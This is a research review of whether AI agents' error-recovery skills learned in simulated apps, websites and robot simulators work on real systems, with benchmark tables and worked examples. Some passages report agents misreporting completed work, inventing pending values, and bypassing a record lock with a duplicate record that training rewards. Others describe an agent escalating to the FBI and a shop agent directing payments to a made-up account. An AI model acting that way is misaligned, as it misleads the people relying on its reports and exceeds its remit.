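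- If a user receives an asset and now has more than three, the first workflow lowers the user's clearance by one level.
- If a user's clearance changes, the second workflow removes any assets that require a higher level.

The table shows an agent assigning assets D and E to one user. In this version, A, D and E require level 3, and B and C require level 2. These levels are invented.

| Event | Clearance | Assets held | What the agent sees |
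|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 3 | A, B, C | The user's record |
| The agent assigns D | 3 | A, B, C, D | Success |
| The first workflow lowers the clearance | 2 | A, B, C, D | Nothing |
| The second workflow removes A and D | 2 | B, C | Nothing |
| The agent assigns E | 2 | B, C, E | Success |

The agent reports that the user has both new assets, but the user has lost D and A and holds E in breach of the rule. Taking E back would end the breach but would not restore the clearance or asset A, because neither workflow raises a clearance or returns an asset. To recover, the agent would have to find changes that it didn't make and trace them to its first assignment.

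### Results with and without audit logs

Gupta and colleagues tested four models from late 2025 on 50 such tasks, averaging 13 actions each. In one condition, agents saw only the tools' normal responses. In the other, they also saw an audit log that listed the fields changed after each action, with their old and new values.

| Model | Reached the goal, no log | Reached the goal, with log | Goal reached and no rule broken, no log | Goal reached and no rule broken, with log |
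|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 32% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 42% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 58% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 8% | 14% |

With the log, GPT-5.1 completed seven tasks without breaking a rule, up from one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed fifteen, up from two. Both increases are roughly sevenfold, but the starting counts were very low and the tasks are variations on just ten templates, so the exact ratios mean little. All four models improved, so the direction of the effect is clear.

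A separate test covered only the detection step of recovery. Models read a record of completed actions and had to name the broken rule and the action that broke it. They succeeded in 4–6% of cases without the log and 24–42% with it. When the record contained only one violation, accuracy rose from 10–20% to 70–80%. Records with several violations were also about twice as long, averaging 109,000 tokens (word fragments), which may have made them harder.

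The benchmark did not score repairs. But Gupta and colleagues observed that agents generally made no attempt to reverse a violation.

### Missing information and weak reasoning

The improvement with audit logs shows that agents failed partly because they couldn't see what had changed. Even with the logs, they broke a rule in 48% to 62% of the tasks where they reached the goal. They lost track of records that changed several times, and considered a task complete after a workflow had undone it. No model recognised the tasks that the rules made impossible, although the prompt included an instruction to report them. The prompt also included an instruction to follow the steps in order, which may have caused some of the violations.

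An agent that could predict side effects would know what to avoid or check. Gupta and colleagues tested this by asking models to list the field changes that an action would cause. They scored the overlap between the predicted and actual changes:

overlap = correct predictions / all changes that were predicted, occurred, or both

If an action causes ten changes and the model predicts six, four of them correctly, the overlap is 4 / (10 + 6 − 4), or 33%. Three leading models averaged 18% to 22% on this measure.

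In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) separated missing information from weak reasoning more directly. They ran invented tables and rules on a live ServiceNow instance and asked models to predict the changes, with or without the relevant rules in the prompt. For changes that spread to other tables, four leading models scored 0–4% without the rules and 64–69% with them. The scoring gave credit for naming the right field even if the value was wrong.

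Missing rules therefore explain most, but not all, of the failure in this test. In two closely examined cases, models with all the rules still missed new records, lost track of later steps in a chain, or accounted for only one of the several records that a rule changed.

### Learning one company's rules

Training a model on one set of simulated companies may not help it much with another. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues trained three open models to predict changes in simulated companies, then tested them on companies with unfamiliar tables and rules. On a stricter score that also required the right values, the trained Gemma 4 31B got 91.6% on familiar kinds of companies but 41.3% on the new ones, up from 38.0% before training. Qwen 3.6 27B got 82.0% on familiar kinds and 40.5% on the new ones, up from 39.0%. The training carried over better for Qwen 3.5 27B, whose score on the new companies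 rose from 40.4% to 50.9%.

Agents can instead look up the rules in the system they are working in. On the same stricter score, GPT-5 reached 9.8% without the rules, 32.1% when it could search for them, and 41.8% when the prompt included them. Looking them up works only if the company lets the agent read its rules.

Rules also change, and agents may not notice when one disappears. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) let three models explore a live ServiceNow instance with 25 hidden rules and write down how it behaved. The researchers then modified one rule, added another and removed a third, without announcing the changes. All three models updated their notes on the modified rule and added the new one, but none deleted the removed rule.

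Each model had tried an action that used to trigger the removed rule, seen no effect, and read a list of active rules that no longer included it. Mishra and colleagues explain that an agent looks for a cause when it sees an unexpected value, but a missing effect leaves only an empty field. The agents' procedure had no step for comparing the result with their predictions.

The removed rule calculated the total for each line of an order. An agent that relied on such a rule could change an order from one $40 kettle to two and leave the total at $40. To catch silent failures like this, the agent has to check that expected side effects happened, as well as look for unexpected ones.

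### Damage after the episode ends

Delay causes a different problem, which better visibility at the time of the action can't solve. Suppose an agent learning to issue refunds finds a customer's record locked and works around the lock by creating a second record for the same customer. This invented timeline shows what happens in the simulated app and in production.

| Time | Simulated app | Production |
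|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The agent starts the task | The agent starts the task |
| 12:01 | It creates a second customer record | It creates a second customer record |
| 12:03 | The refund succeeds, the script awards full marks, and the app resets | The refund succeeds |
| 02:00 the next day | Nothing happens because the run is over | A nightly job merges the two records and overwrites the customer's address with a blank field |

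In reinforcement learning, the credit for an action at time t comes from the rewards between then and the end of the episode, T:

credit = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

Here the episode ends after three minutes, so the score doesn't include the damage that occurs fourteen hours after the start. The workaround earns full marks, so training makes the agent more likely to use it. The agent also never sees the damaged record, so it doesn't practise recognising or repairing it.

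Extending the episode to the next morning might not be enough. Some training methods give later rewards less weight. If the weight falls by 1% a minute, a penalty after fourteen hours counts for 0.99⁸⁴⁰, or about 0.02%, of its full value. Even at full weight, a single penalty doesn't show which of the day's actions caused the damage.

Errors can also stay hidden within a single run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

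### Stale reads

Even a delay of less than a second can mislead an agent that checks its work. Cloud services often keep several copies of their data, and a change takes time to reach them all. If the agent reads from a copy that hasn't received the change, it gets old data. This design is called eventual consistency because the copies agree once the change has reached them all.

DynamoDB, a database from Amazon's cloud business AWS, works this way by default. An application that updates an item and immediately reads it may see the old version, according to AWS's *DAX and DynamoDB consistency models*. An AWS support article describes a case where a write returns the success code 200 but the next read doesn't find the new record. AWS's *Consistency* gives the usual delay for SimpleDB, another Amazon database, as less than a second.

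When search results can lag behind writes, as Stripe's can, an agent that can't find a record it has just created may create a duplicate. In a simulated app with a single database, an immediate check is always accurate, so training there can teach agents to trust such checks too much. Repeating a write is less risky if it only sets a field to a fixed value, such as a new address.

AWS recommends either waiting briefly and reading again or requesting a strongly consistent read, which reflects every earlier write that the service confirmed. With a strongly consistent read, the agent doesn't have to guess how long to wait, but the read can be slower, and the agent can request it only if its tool offers that setting.

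### Delayed replies

*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope when a tool's reply arrives late. Agents received two or three simulated tasks at once. After each call, the simulator returned a notice that the result was not ready, and the agent could work on another task until the result arrived. Of the 19 models tested, all now old, GPT-4.1 did best, completing every task correctly in 38.1% of 712 test cases, compared with 31.3% for GPT-5.

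Weaker models often took the next step before a delayed result arrived, and sometimes made up the values they were waiting for. When Shi and colleagues set every delay to two conversation turns, ten of twelve models scored lower than in the main test. GPT-4.1 fell to 26.4%, but Qwen-Max rose from 25.6% to 30.8%.

These results concern waiting, which is one part of recovery. The simulator told the agent that a result was pending and later delivered it. In the nightly job example, the agent has no pending result to wait for because its last call has already succeeded.

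### Harm that appears weeks later

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a test in which harm appears weeks after its cause. An agent buys stock for a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. If it buys too little to fill restaurants' orders, the restaurants gradually order less. Three weeks of 10% shortfalls cut a customer's orders by about two-thirds. The agent can prevent this by turning on "cover", which fills shortfalls from a local market at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

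Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, ran 323 quarters in which customers reacted to shortfalls. In 69 of the 323 (21.4%), the agent wrote that its own shortfalls were reducing orders. In just 12 of the 323 (3.7%), it also protected all six customers within three days of making that connection. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 and didn't turn on cover until day 71.

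The 3.7% figure understates how careful the models were, because some turned on cover early. By day 14, GPT-6 Astra had covered 93.5% of its customers' product lines and had little left to correct. But other changes to cover may have had nothing to do with the harm. Bansal and colleagues also ran a version of each business in which customers didn't react. Agents made broad changes to their cover midway through 11% of quarters in that version, compared with 20% when customers reacted, so about half of the changes made when customers reacted might have happened anyway.

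The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B. Rewarding it for single decisions about ordering onions raised its training score but lowered profit over the full quarter. Large orders for one product used cash and storage that other products needed, and the reward did not account for this effect.

Longer episodes worked better. The agent took over recorded quarters between days 60 and 85, and earned a reward only if its end-of-quarter profit beat the original run's. When Bansal and colleagues tested it on a new simulated business, it turned off cover midway through a quarter 1.0 times on average, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained model. It had losses above $10,000 in one of twelve quarters, compared with three for the untrained model.

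Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain could be due to chance. The agent wrote about the effects of empty shelves only slightly more often after training (85.6%) than before (84.7%), so training seems to have made it more consistent rather than more observant.

### Audit logs, later checks and longer episodes

Audit logs can reveal hidden side effects, but reading them made each task 1.6 to 2.9 times as expensive in Gupta and colleagues' tests. The cost per task rose from $0.14 to $0.41 for GPT-5.1 and from $3.08 to $5.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. Many companies also restrict access to their logs, and even a complete log can't show damage that hasn't happened yet.

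Logs don't always identify the cause of a change. Mishra and colleagues found that their logs recorded changes to fields but not which rule had made them, and omitted newly created records. Their agents instead learned the rules by experiment, using between 91 and 480 actions across the four versions of the system. On a production system, such experiments would change real records, so a company would need to run them in a copy and keep that copy's rules up to date.

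Scheduled checks can catch damage that appears later. In the refund example, the harness could read the customer's record again after a minute, in case the first read was stale, and once more the next morning. But each check requires another call, and the agent needs a record of what it did and what it expected to find.

Agents can also fail to keep such records. In SMB Bench, each day starts with a new conversation, and the agent's notes are its only memory of its earlier reasoning. The simulator rejects notes that are too long and returns instructions for splitting them. Gemini 4 Argon recovered on the same day from only 44% of its 1,949 rejections, while the other models recovered from between 91% and 100% of theirs. In 15 of its 54 runs, Gemini 4 Argon went at least 40 days in a row without saving a note.

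Late repairs are harder too, because other people may have edited the customer's record by the next morning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that restoring the agent's own files doesn't undo effects on outside services. One agent in that study spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, and never restored a renamed account.

Longer episodes let training include delayed harm. A simulated app can advance its clock, so developers don't have to wait fourteen hours for a nightly job, but they still pay for every model call. GPT-6 Astra averaged 25.6 calls a day in SMB Bench, or about 2,300 per quarter.

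A simpler option is to end the agent's turn, run the nightly jobs immediately, and then score the result. In the refund example, this would expose the missing address and penalise the workaround. SMB Bench uses a similar shortcut, subtracting an estimate of the orders that dissatisfied customers will not place in the 28 days after the quarter ends. Both methods cover only the delayed effects that developers know about and have built into the simulated app. They can teach an agent to avoid the damage but not to repair it, because the agent's turn ends before the damage appears.

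## Do skills learned in replicas work on live software and with real users?

Practice on imitations of websites or phone apps raised agents' success rates on real ones by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points in the three studies that tested this. The studies counted completed tasks but did not measure recovery, so the agents may have recovered from more failures or simply made fewer mistakes.

### Replicas of four websites

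Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Fara-1.5*. Fara1.5 is a family of Microsoft models that operate a web browser from screenshots. The researchers built replicas of Allrecipes, Apple's website, GitHub (where programmers store code) and Hugging Face (where they share AI models). They recorded people using each site, and a coding agent turned the recordings into a working copy with its own database. People then reviewed the copy, usually over three to five rounds, until it behaved like the site in the recordings.

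The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5 9B, to imitate GPT-5.4's successful runs of tasks on the replicas. They then tested the smaller model on the live websites with tasks from WebVoyager, an existing benchmark.

| Live website | Tasks | Control model | Model also trained on replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 40 | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Apple | 32 | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hugging Face | 37 | 59.5% | 73.0% |
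| GitHub | 41 | 75.6% | 85.4% |
| All four | 150 | 73.4% | 83.4% |

The task counts are inferred from the percentages (for example, 87.5% is 35 out of 40). By these counts, the model trained on replicas completed 125 tasks and the control model completed 110. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points. The improvement is therefore probably real, but it could be well below or above 10 points.

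The control model and the replica-trained model started from the same base model and learned from the same small amount of data from unrelated websites, just enough to operate the harness. The replica-trained model also learned from the replica runs, so some of its advantage may come from extra practice rather than from familiarity with the four sites. Giving the control model an equal amount of practice on replicas of other sites would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

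The skill carried over even though the live sites also differed from the replicas in layout, advertisements, delays and changing content. The full Fara1.5-9B model, which was trained on a much larger mix of data that included live websites, completed 89.8% of the tasks. Practice on replicas therefore closed about 60% of the gap between the control model and the full one.

### Why these tests reveal little about recovery

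Agents had few failures to recover from in the live tests. The researchers ran the browser through a hosting service that makes websites less likely to block an agent. If a site blocked the agent anyway, they ran the task again without the service. This is a reasonable way to test browsing skill, but it means the harness handled blocking, a common kind of live failure, for the agent.

A language model also classified the errors in Fara1.5-9B's live runs. Of the WebVoyager runs it counted, it found that 65.4% had unfinished tasks and only 2.7% had errors it attributed to the website, such as a page that failed to load or a login wall. On WebTailBench, a harder set of live tasks, it attributed errors to the website in 10.1% of runs.

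The agent was also not supposed to take irreversible steps on live sites. Whenever it asked the user a question, the harness sent a fixed reply telling it to continue without taking any. The agent therefore never had to work out whether a payment had gone through, which is the hardest part of the kettle refund.

The agent could take such steps in six other simulated apps, including an email app and a calendar. Fara1.5-9B completed 71.8% of new tasks in these apps, compared with 79.4% for the GPT-5.4 agent that had produced its training examples. The researchers checked changes by comparing the database before and after each task and accepting only the intended difference, so the check should catch a duplicate message. They did not repeat these tasks on live email or calendar services, so the study has no live score for actions with consequences.

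The choice of training examples may have removed some good recoveries. A run had to be efficient as well as correct, and a language model marked it down for redundant clicks or repeated checks of the same information. Most such checks waste time, but an agent that looks up a refund twice because the first result may be out of date can look just as wasteful. Awadallah and colleagues did not test how this filter affected recovery.

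### Generated websites

Building a replica takes recordings and human review for every site. In *INFINITEWEB*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model generate websites from a short description, such as "online bookstore", and a screenshot to imitate. They used reinforcement learning on 600 tasks from these sites to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model for operating computers, then tested it on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites.

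| Training tasks | Success on live websites |
|---|---|
| None | 23.0% |
| 200 | 25.3% |
| 400 | 27.3% |
| 600 | 28.7% |

The full gain of 5.7 points equals about 17 tasks. Results varied by only about one point between repeated runs, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also more impressive than its size suggests, because the model had never practised on copies of these sites. Even so, the model failed more than 70% of the tasks.

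Live success depended heavily on the quality of the generated sites. When the researchers trained the same model on 600 tasks from websites written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, live success reached only 23.7%. Those websites averaged 4.9 pages rather than 12.6, and their pages were less consistent with each other. More training on low-quality replicas may therefore not help.

A few examples suggest that the training improved recovery. The researchers looked for desktop tasks that the untrained model always failed and the trained model always completed. In one, the agent had to switch a code editor's language to Arabic. The untrained model scrolled through part of the list, decided Arabic wasn't there and gave up after five steps. The trained model typed the name, scrolled, cleared the box and tried again until it found the option. In another task, the untrained model attached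 a file to an email and then spent its remaining eleven steps opening and closing the file picker. The trained model finished the task in five steps.

These examples illustrate persistence and an ability to stop repeating useless actions, but they don't show how common either is. They also involve an agent's own confusion rather than a failing service. InfiniteWeb's sites could not have taught agents to handle a failing service, because they keep all their data in the browser and have no server that could time out or refuse a request. They also have no login pages, and the instructions for inventing tasks exclude verification steps, such as checking that a page has loaded or that a price is right. Persistence learned on these sites would help an agent search a menu, but could prolong an outage if the agent kept retrying after hitting a rate limit.

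### Phone apps

Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *PhoneWorld*, because their control agent also trained on real apps. They built 34 imitations of Android apps from screenshots and recordings of the originals, then trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter agent by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. The control practised only on real apps, and the other version split its practice equally between real apps and imitations.

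On 150 tasks on real phones, the agent that practiced on real apps completed 40.67%, and the agent that did half its practice in replicas completed 45.33%. The difference is seven tasks and could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 5.7 percentage points. On AndroidWorld, a resettable benchmark, the second agent also did better, completing 83.2% of tasks compared with 77.2%. The results suggest that developers can replace half of an agent's practice on real apps with replicas without making it worse, but they don't show what an agent would learn from replicas alone.

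The researchers also audited four of the replicas, weighting each page by how often people visited it in the recordings. The replicas displayed pages accounting for 97.7% of visits and let the agent navigate to pages accounting for 92.4%, but the functions worked on pages accounting for only 73.0%. An agent following the usual route would rarely notice what was missing, but one looking for another route after a failure would be more likely to reach a button that did nothing.

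An app built from recordings probably also lacks rare failures. If no payment error occurred during recording, the coding agent has no example to copy. Developers would need to add such failures deliberately, as in fault injection.

### Gains on other benchmarks

Other studies trained agents in one simulated setting and tested them in another, without using a production system. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on the support desk of a fictional computer parts shop. The simulation has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, including orders, warranties and support tickets. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, an open model, on 1,000 tasks and tested it on 150 others and on outside benchmarks.

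| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New Corecraft tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% |
| BFCL, several function calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL, simple function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| τ²-Bench, retail customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks with many applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

Except on simple function calls, Corecraft's gains on outside benchmarks are larger than Bench2Robust's gains of 0.9 to 2.7 points on new kinds of task. This does not show that Corecraft teaches better recovery, because Bench2Robust measured success under injected faults and Corecraft measured ordinary success.

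Training also made the model more consistent, which matters to a business that needs the same task to work every day. It completed 19 of 108 Toolathlon tasks in all three attempts, up from 10 before training. The average number of turns per task rose from 27.9 to 33.2. Mehta and colleagues interpret this as more thorough exploration and checking, but they did not count how many of the extra turns corrected an error.

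Corecraft does contain at least one realistic silent failure. Its order search returns at most ten results at a time and doesn't indicate whether there are more. When GPT-5.2 had to find every order for a product in November, it received exactly ten, the oldest from November 18, and treated them as the complete list. The tool was working as designed, with no injected fault, and the agent needed to notice that a full page of results might not be the last one.

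Mehta and colleagues do not report whether training reduced this mistake. The improvements they describe are in ordering the steps of a task, applying rules and writing clearer replies. A language model set the reward by assessing the final reply, so an agent that issued two refunds and reported one could earn full marks unless the scoring criteria exposed the duplicate.

Another problem is that many generated websites are broken, as Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*. In 500 websites written by a language model, agents could complete only 48.6% of the tasks. Some links led nowhere, for example, and some forms had no submit button. After automatic checks and repairs, agents could complete 94.8%.

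The researchers then trained a program with fewer than 10 million parameters to choose actions on web pages. The results may not carry over to the language models used elsewhere in this field, which are far larger. Training on repaired websites instead of raw ones raised the program's success rate from 12.4% to 18.6% on part of the WebArena benchmark, from 29.6% to 43.8% on WebShop, and from 38.9% to 55.4% on MiniWoB++. Part of the gain came from a more detailed reward on the repaired sites. With a reward only for finishing the task, training on the repaired sites gave success rates of 14.7%, 37.2% and 48.5%.

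If a form has no submit button, every attempt fails, so the agent can't learn which response was better. When the researchers put different defects back into repaired websites, those that made tasks impossible harmed learning the most, although they were not the most common. But an agent trained on fully repaired websites gets no practice with the broken links it will meet on live sites. Developers can inject faults without making tasks impossible if, as in Bench2Robust, they decide in advance which response should work.

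### Real business software in a test installation

None of this training took place on real enterprise software. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested existing models on such software, using isolated installations of ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext (which companies use to manage accounts and stock). Error messages came from the software itself, not from an injector, but no real customers or money depended on these installations.

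The study compared agents that used a prepared set of tools, agents that clicked through web pages, and agents that wrote their own commands in a terminal. Across four models and 729 tasks, agents with prepared tools completed 33% to 39% of tasks, while terminal agents completed 73% to 79%. Web agents completed 69% to 80%, usually at a much higher cost.

In one task, ordering an iPad, recovery depended on how the agent could access the software. The agent with prepared tools found the iPad in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering it, so it created a support ticket and failed. The web agent couldn't navigate the page. The terminal agent first formatted its request incorrectly and fixed the format by saving the request to a file. It also got 404 errors because it sent the request to addresses that didn't exist, but it tried others and placed the order.

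The terminal agent could explore safely because its failed requests had not taken effect. If a request had timed out after placing the order, the agent might have bought a second iPad by trying another address.

Bechard and colleagues scored agents on the final state of the system, not on recovery, so the iPad order is only an example and doesn't show how often agents recover from loud errors.

### Simulated customers and real ones

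A customer-service agent's results also depend on what the customer does, and most benchmarks use a language model to play the customer. To test how realistic this is, Zhou et al. (2026, a different paper from AgentRobustBench) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with 451 people across 165 tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 for realism, compared with 92.7 for humans. Simulated customers also pushed back less than people did when the agent made a mistake.

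Agreeable simulated customers make recovery look easier than it is. Suppose the agent refunds $28 for the kettle instead of $40. A simulated customer may thank the agent and end the conversation. A real customer is more likely to object, perhaps with only "that's wrong", and may also complain about the delivery. The agent then has to work out which complaint is justified, find that $12 is missing, refund only that amount and explain what happened. It can fail at any of these steps, and a simulation in which the customer accepts the wrong refund doesn't test them.

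A benchmark that checks the database would still mark the $28 refund as wrong. But it would not measure how the agent handles a dispute, and an agent trained on it would get little practice with disputes. If the score came from the simulated customer's rating, the mistake might not count.

Pushback can also help an agent when a customer reports an error that the software did not. Agents might therefore recover from visible mistakes more often with real customers than with simulated ones. Customers can't help with damage they don't see, such as when a nightly job erases their address. The realism scores describe how customers behave, not how often agents recover, so they don't show which effect is larger.

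The same caution applies to tests where an agent can ask staff for help. In Limbo, the strongest models avoided many duplicate payments by asking a simulated operator what had happened. A real operator might take an hour to answer, or might not know.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Two experiments from 2025 come close to testing the same kind of agent in a simulation and in a real business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, simulates a vending machine business in which an agent has to stock the machine, set prices and stay profitable for months. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month.

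In the simulation, agents failed mainly because they misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on long tangents from which they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that goods had arrived when they had not, and failed to restock the machine. It then decided to close the business. When the simulator kept charging the $2 daily fee, the model tried to report the charges to the FBI.

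In the office, much of the trouble came from dealing with people. Employees talked the agent into discounts and free items, and it sold some goods at a loss. For a while, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Vending-Bench could not have revealed the weakness for discounts, because it calculates sales with a formula based on factors such as price and season, and no simulated customer can ask for a better deal.

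This comparison is only suggestive. The two experiments used different versions of Claude, both now old, the real shop ran only once, and neither experiment included a count of recoveries. But one episode in the office shows how an apparent recovery can fail to last. An employee pointed out that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when almost all of the shop's customers worked there. The agent agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, which would have counted as a recovery if the test had ended there, but within days it was offering them again.

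## Do recovery skills learned in simulation work on real robots?

Robots that learn in simulation to get up after a fall can usually do so on real, open ground. They succeed less often when objects block them, and repairing a mistake with their hands is harder still. Robotics is a useful comparison for software agents because researchers have trained robots to recover in simulation and then counted recoveries on real machines.

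### Domain randomisation

No simulator matches the real world exactly. The real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or the real motors slower to respond. Domain randomisation means training a robot in many slightly different simulations, so that reality is likely to fall within the range it has practised. At the start of each practice run, the simulator draws a random set of physical properties, μ. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average score:

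average over μ of J(π, μ)

J(π, μ) is the expected score of policy π in a simulation with properties μ. An early example, *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), randomized 95 properties in simulations of a robot pushing a puck. These included the mass of each part of the robot, the puck's friction, sensor errors, and the time between actions, which represented delay.

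Recovery skills learned in simulation can work on real robots even if the simulator is inaccurate. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) note in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a policy can transfer if it is robust to the differences between the simulated and real environments. For example, if a robot can stand up on any floor with a friction coefficient between 0.3 and 1.6, the simulator doesn't need to match the real floor's friction exactly.

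According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a review of 232 works by He and Xu (2026), developers still choose how widely to vary each simulated property largely by trial and error. Varying a property also can't correct a model that has the wrong form. In one early case they describe, randomisation alone was not enough for a four-legged robot, and its developers first had to simulate its motors more accurately. Some methods train for the worst simulated conditions instead of the average. This makes a robot more cautious, which is useful when failure has serious consequences but otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily.

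### Getting up after a fall

Training robots in simulation to recover from falls already worked well in 2019. In *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter (2019) trained ANYmal, a dog-sized robot, entirely in simulation. The real robot fell more than 100 times and failed to recover only three times. It failed when a joint had turned through a full circle or more, which had rarely happened in training.

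Humanoid robots are harder to get upright because they are tall and narrow. In *HiFAR*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a 118-centimetre humanoid that had learned in simulation to stand up. It got up in all 20 trials where it started face up and all 20 where it started face down, taking just under three seconds on average.

During training, the researchers varied the mass of the robot's torso by up to 20%, but in simulated tests the robot still stood up every time with 80% extra mass. When they doubled the mass, it always recovered from lying face down but never from lying face up.

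In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid in simulation with randomised friction, command delays of 10 to 40 milliseconds, and errors of up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in the joint readings. The real robot then stood up in all 10 trials without any retuning, but in three of them its joints began to oscillate rapidly once it was up, and the researchers intervened for safety. They attribute the oscillation to a remaining mismatch in damping, although they had varied damping by up to 25% in training. If success required staying up unaided, the robot would have succeeded in seven trials. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

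A method that scores almost perfectly in simulation can still fail on a real robot. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares its method, FIRM, with an earlier method, HoST, and with the robot manufacturer's controller.

| Controller | Simulated flat ground | Real mat | Real slippery surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoST | 99.4% | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
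| FIRM | 96.3% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Manufacturer's | Not reported | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

A rival team ran HoST in this comparison, and HoST's own developers might have obtained better results. Simulated flat ground was also too easy to reveal a difference between the two methods. On simulated uneven ground, HoST succeeded 23.2% of the time and FIRM 93.2%, which agrees much better with the real results. The manufacturer's controller plays back a fixed sequence of movements, yet it did as well as FIRM on the mat and almost as well on the slippery surface. A scripted response may be enough for a common and predictable failure, just as an automatic retry in the harness can handle many rate limits.

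After getting up, a robot still has to return to its task. In *ReLoco* (2026), researchers kicked a humanoid while it was walking or running, and it kept or resumed its motion in all 20 counted trials. It fell, got up and carried on in only four of these. The researchers excluded one further trial because the kick triggered the robot's hardware protection.

### Obstacles that training did not include

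A humanoid robot trained in simulation recovered much less reliably when real objects lay on top of it. In *ROOF*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the robot to get up from beneath a single simulated plate, randomising friction, body mass, motor strength, command delay and plate mass. In simulation, it recovered in 98.6% of trials under loose plates of varying size and weight. The real robot recovered in all 20 trials on open ground but in only 95 of 150 (63%) under obstacles.

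| Real scene | Recoveries |
|---|---|
| Open ground | 20 of 20 |
| Long wooden box | 12 of 14 |
| Loose planks on a block | 8 of 10 |
| Table | 27 of 35 |
| Single board | 10 of 13 |
| Equipment case | 12 of 16 |
| Pile of timber | 19 of 33 |
| Board and ladder | 7 of 29 |

The ladder caused a kind of failure that was absent from training, and varying the weight of a plate, however widely, would not have produced it. As the robot pushed upwards, an arm could slip between the rungs and catch on one at the forearm. The robot had no camera or touch sensor to detect this, only measurements of its own joints and movement.

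Tests in the same simulator show that an ordinary get-up skill can carry over poorly to a new kind of obstacle. HoST and another method, HumanUP, were trained only in open space, and both succeeded in about 98% of trials on flat ground. Under a plate that the robot could lift but not push aside, HoST succeeded in 59.8% of trials and HumanUP in 34.4%. Lu and colleagues' robot, which had practised under such plates, succeeded in 88.5%.

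### Recovering from mistakes with objects

Manipulation, or handling objects, is harder to simulate than getting up because small details of contact can decide the outcome. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that real materials deform, friction changes with speed, and surfaces can switch between sticking and slipping. Simulators simplify all of this to run quickly, so a grip that holds in simulation may slip in reality. The goal of recovery also varies more. A fallen robot always needs to stand up, but dropping a pencil, jamming a drawer and knocking over a cup each require a different fix.

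*RecoveryChaining* (Vats, Jha and colleagues, 2024) describes a recovery skill that transferred from simulation to a real robot arm without any practice on the real robot. The arm had ordinary programs for picking up a box, moving it and placing it on a shelf. The researchers first ran these programs in simulation with inaccurate information about the box's position, and saved each state in which the arm hit something. They then trained a recovery policy starting from those states. At each step, the policy could move the arm slightly or hand control back to one of the programs, and it received a reward only if the whole task succeeded.

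In simulation, recovery raised success on the shelf task from 51% to 83%, so it rescued about two-thirds of the attempts that would have failed. With other objects cluttering the shelf, success rose from 38% to 57%, and recovery rescued slightly less than a third. In tests on a real arm, the researchers caused collisions by giving the robot a wrong position for the shelf. The robot recovered in all five trials with a box, all five with a mustard bottle and four of five with a can, although it had trained only with a box.

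The real rate of 14 out of 15 is higher than the simulated one, probably because the real failures were easier to recover from. The robot also had a hand-designed detector that stopped the arm when a force sensor registered a collision, and the method assumes that this happens before the damage becomes irreversible. A software agent has no such protection if it learns of a mistaken refund only after the money has gone.

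### How much of Recova's skill comes from simulation?

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combined simulated and real practice on four tasks: packing a pencil box, stacking rings by size, drawing mahjong tiles, and discarding them. A coding agent built a digital twin, a simulation of one particular workstation. The agent adjusted the objects' positions and contact properties until a recorded movement, replayed in the twin, matched the real camera images. It then attempted the tasks in the twin, diagnosed its failures and developed 25 recovery skills, such as freeing a ring caught on the tip of its peg.

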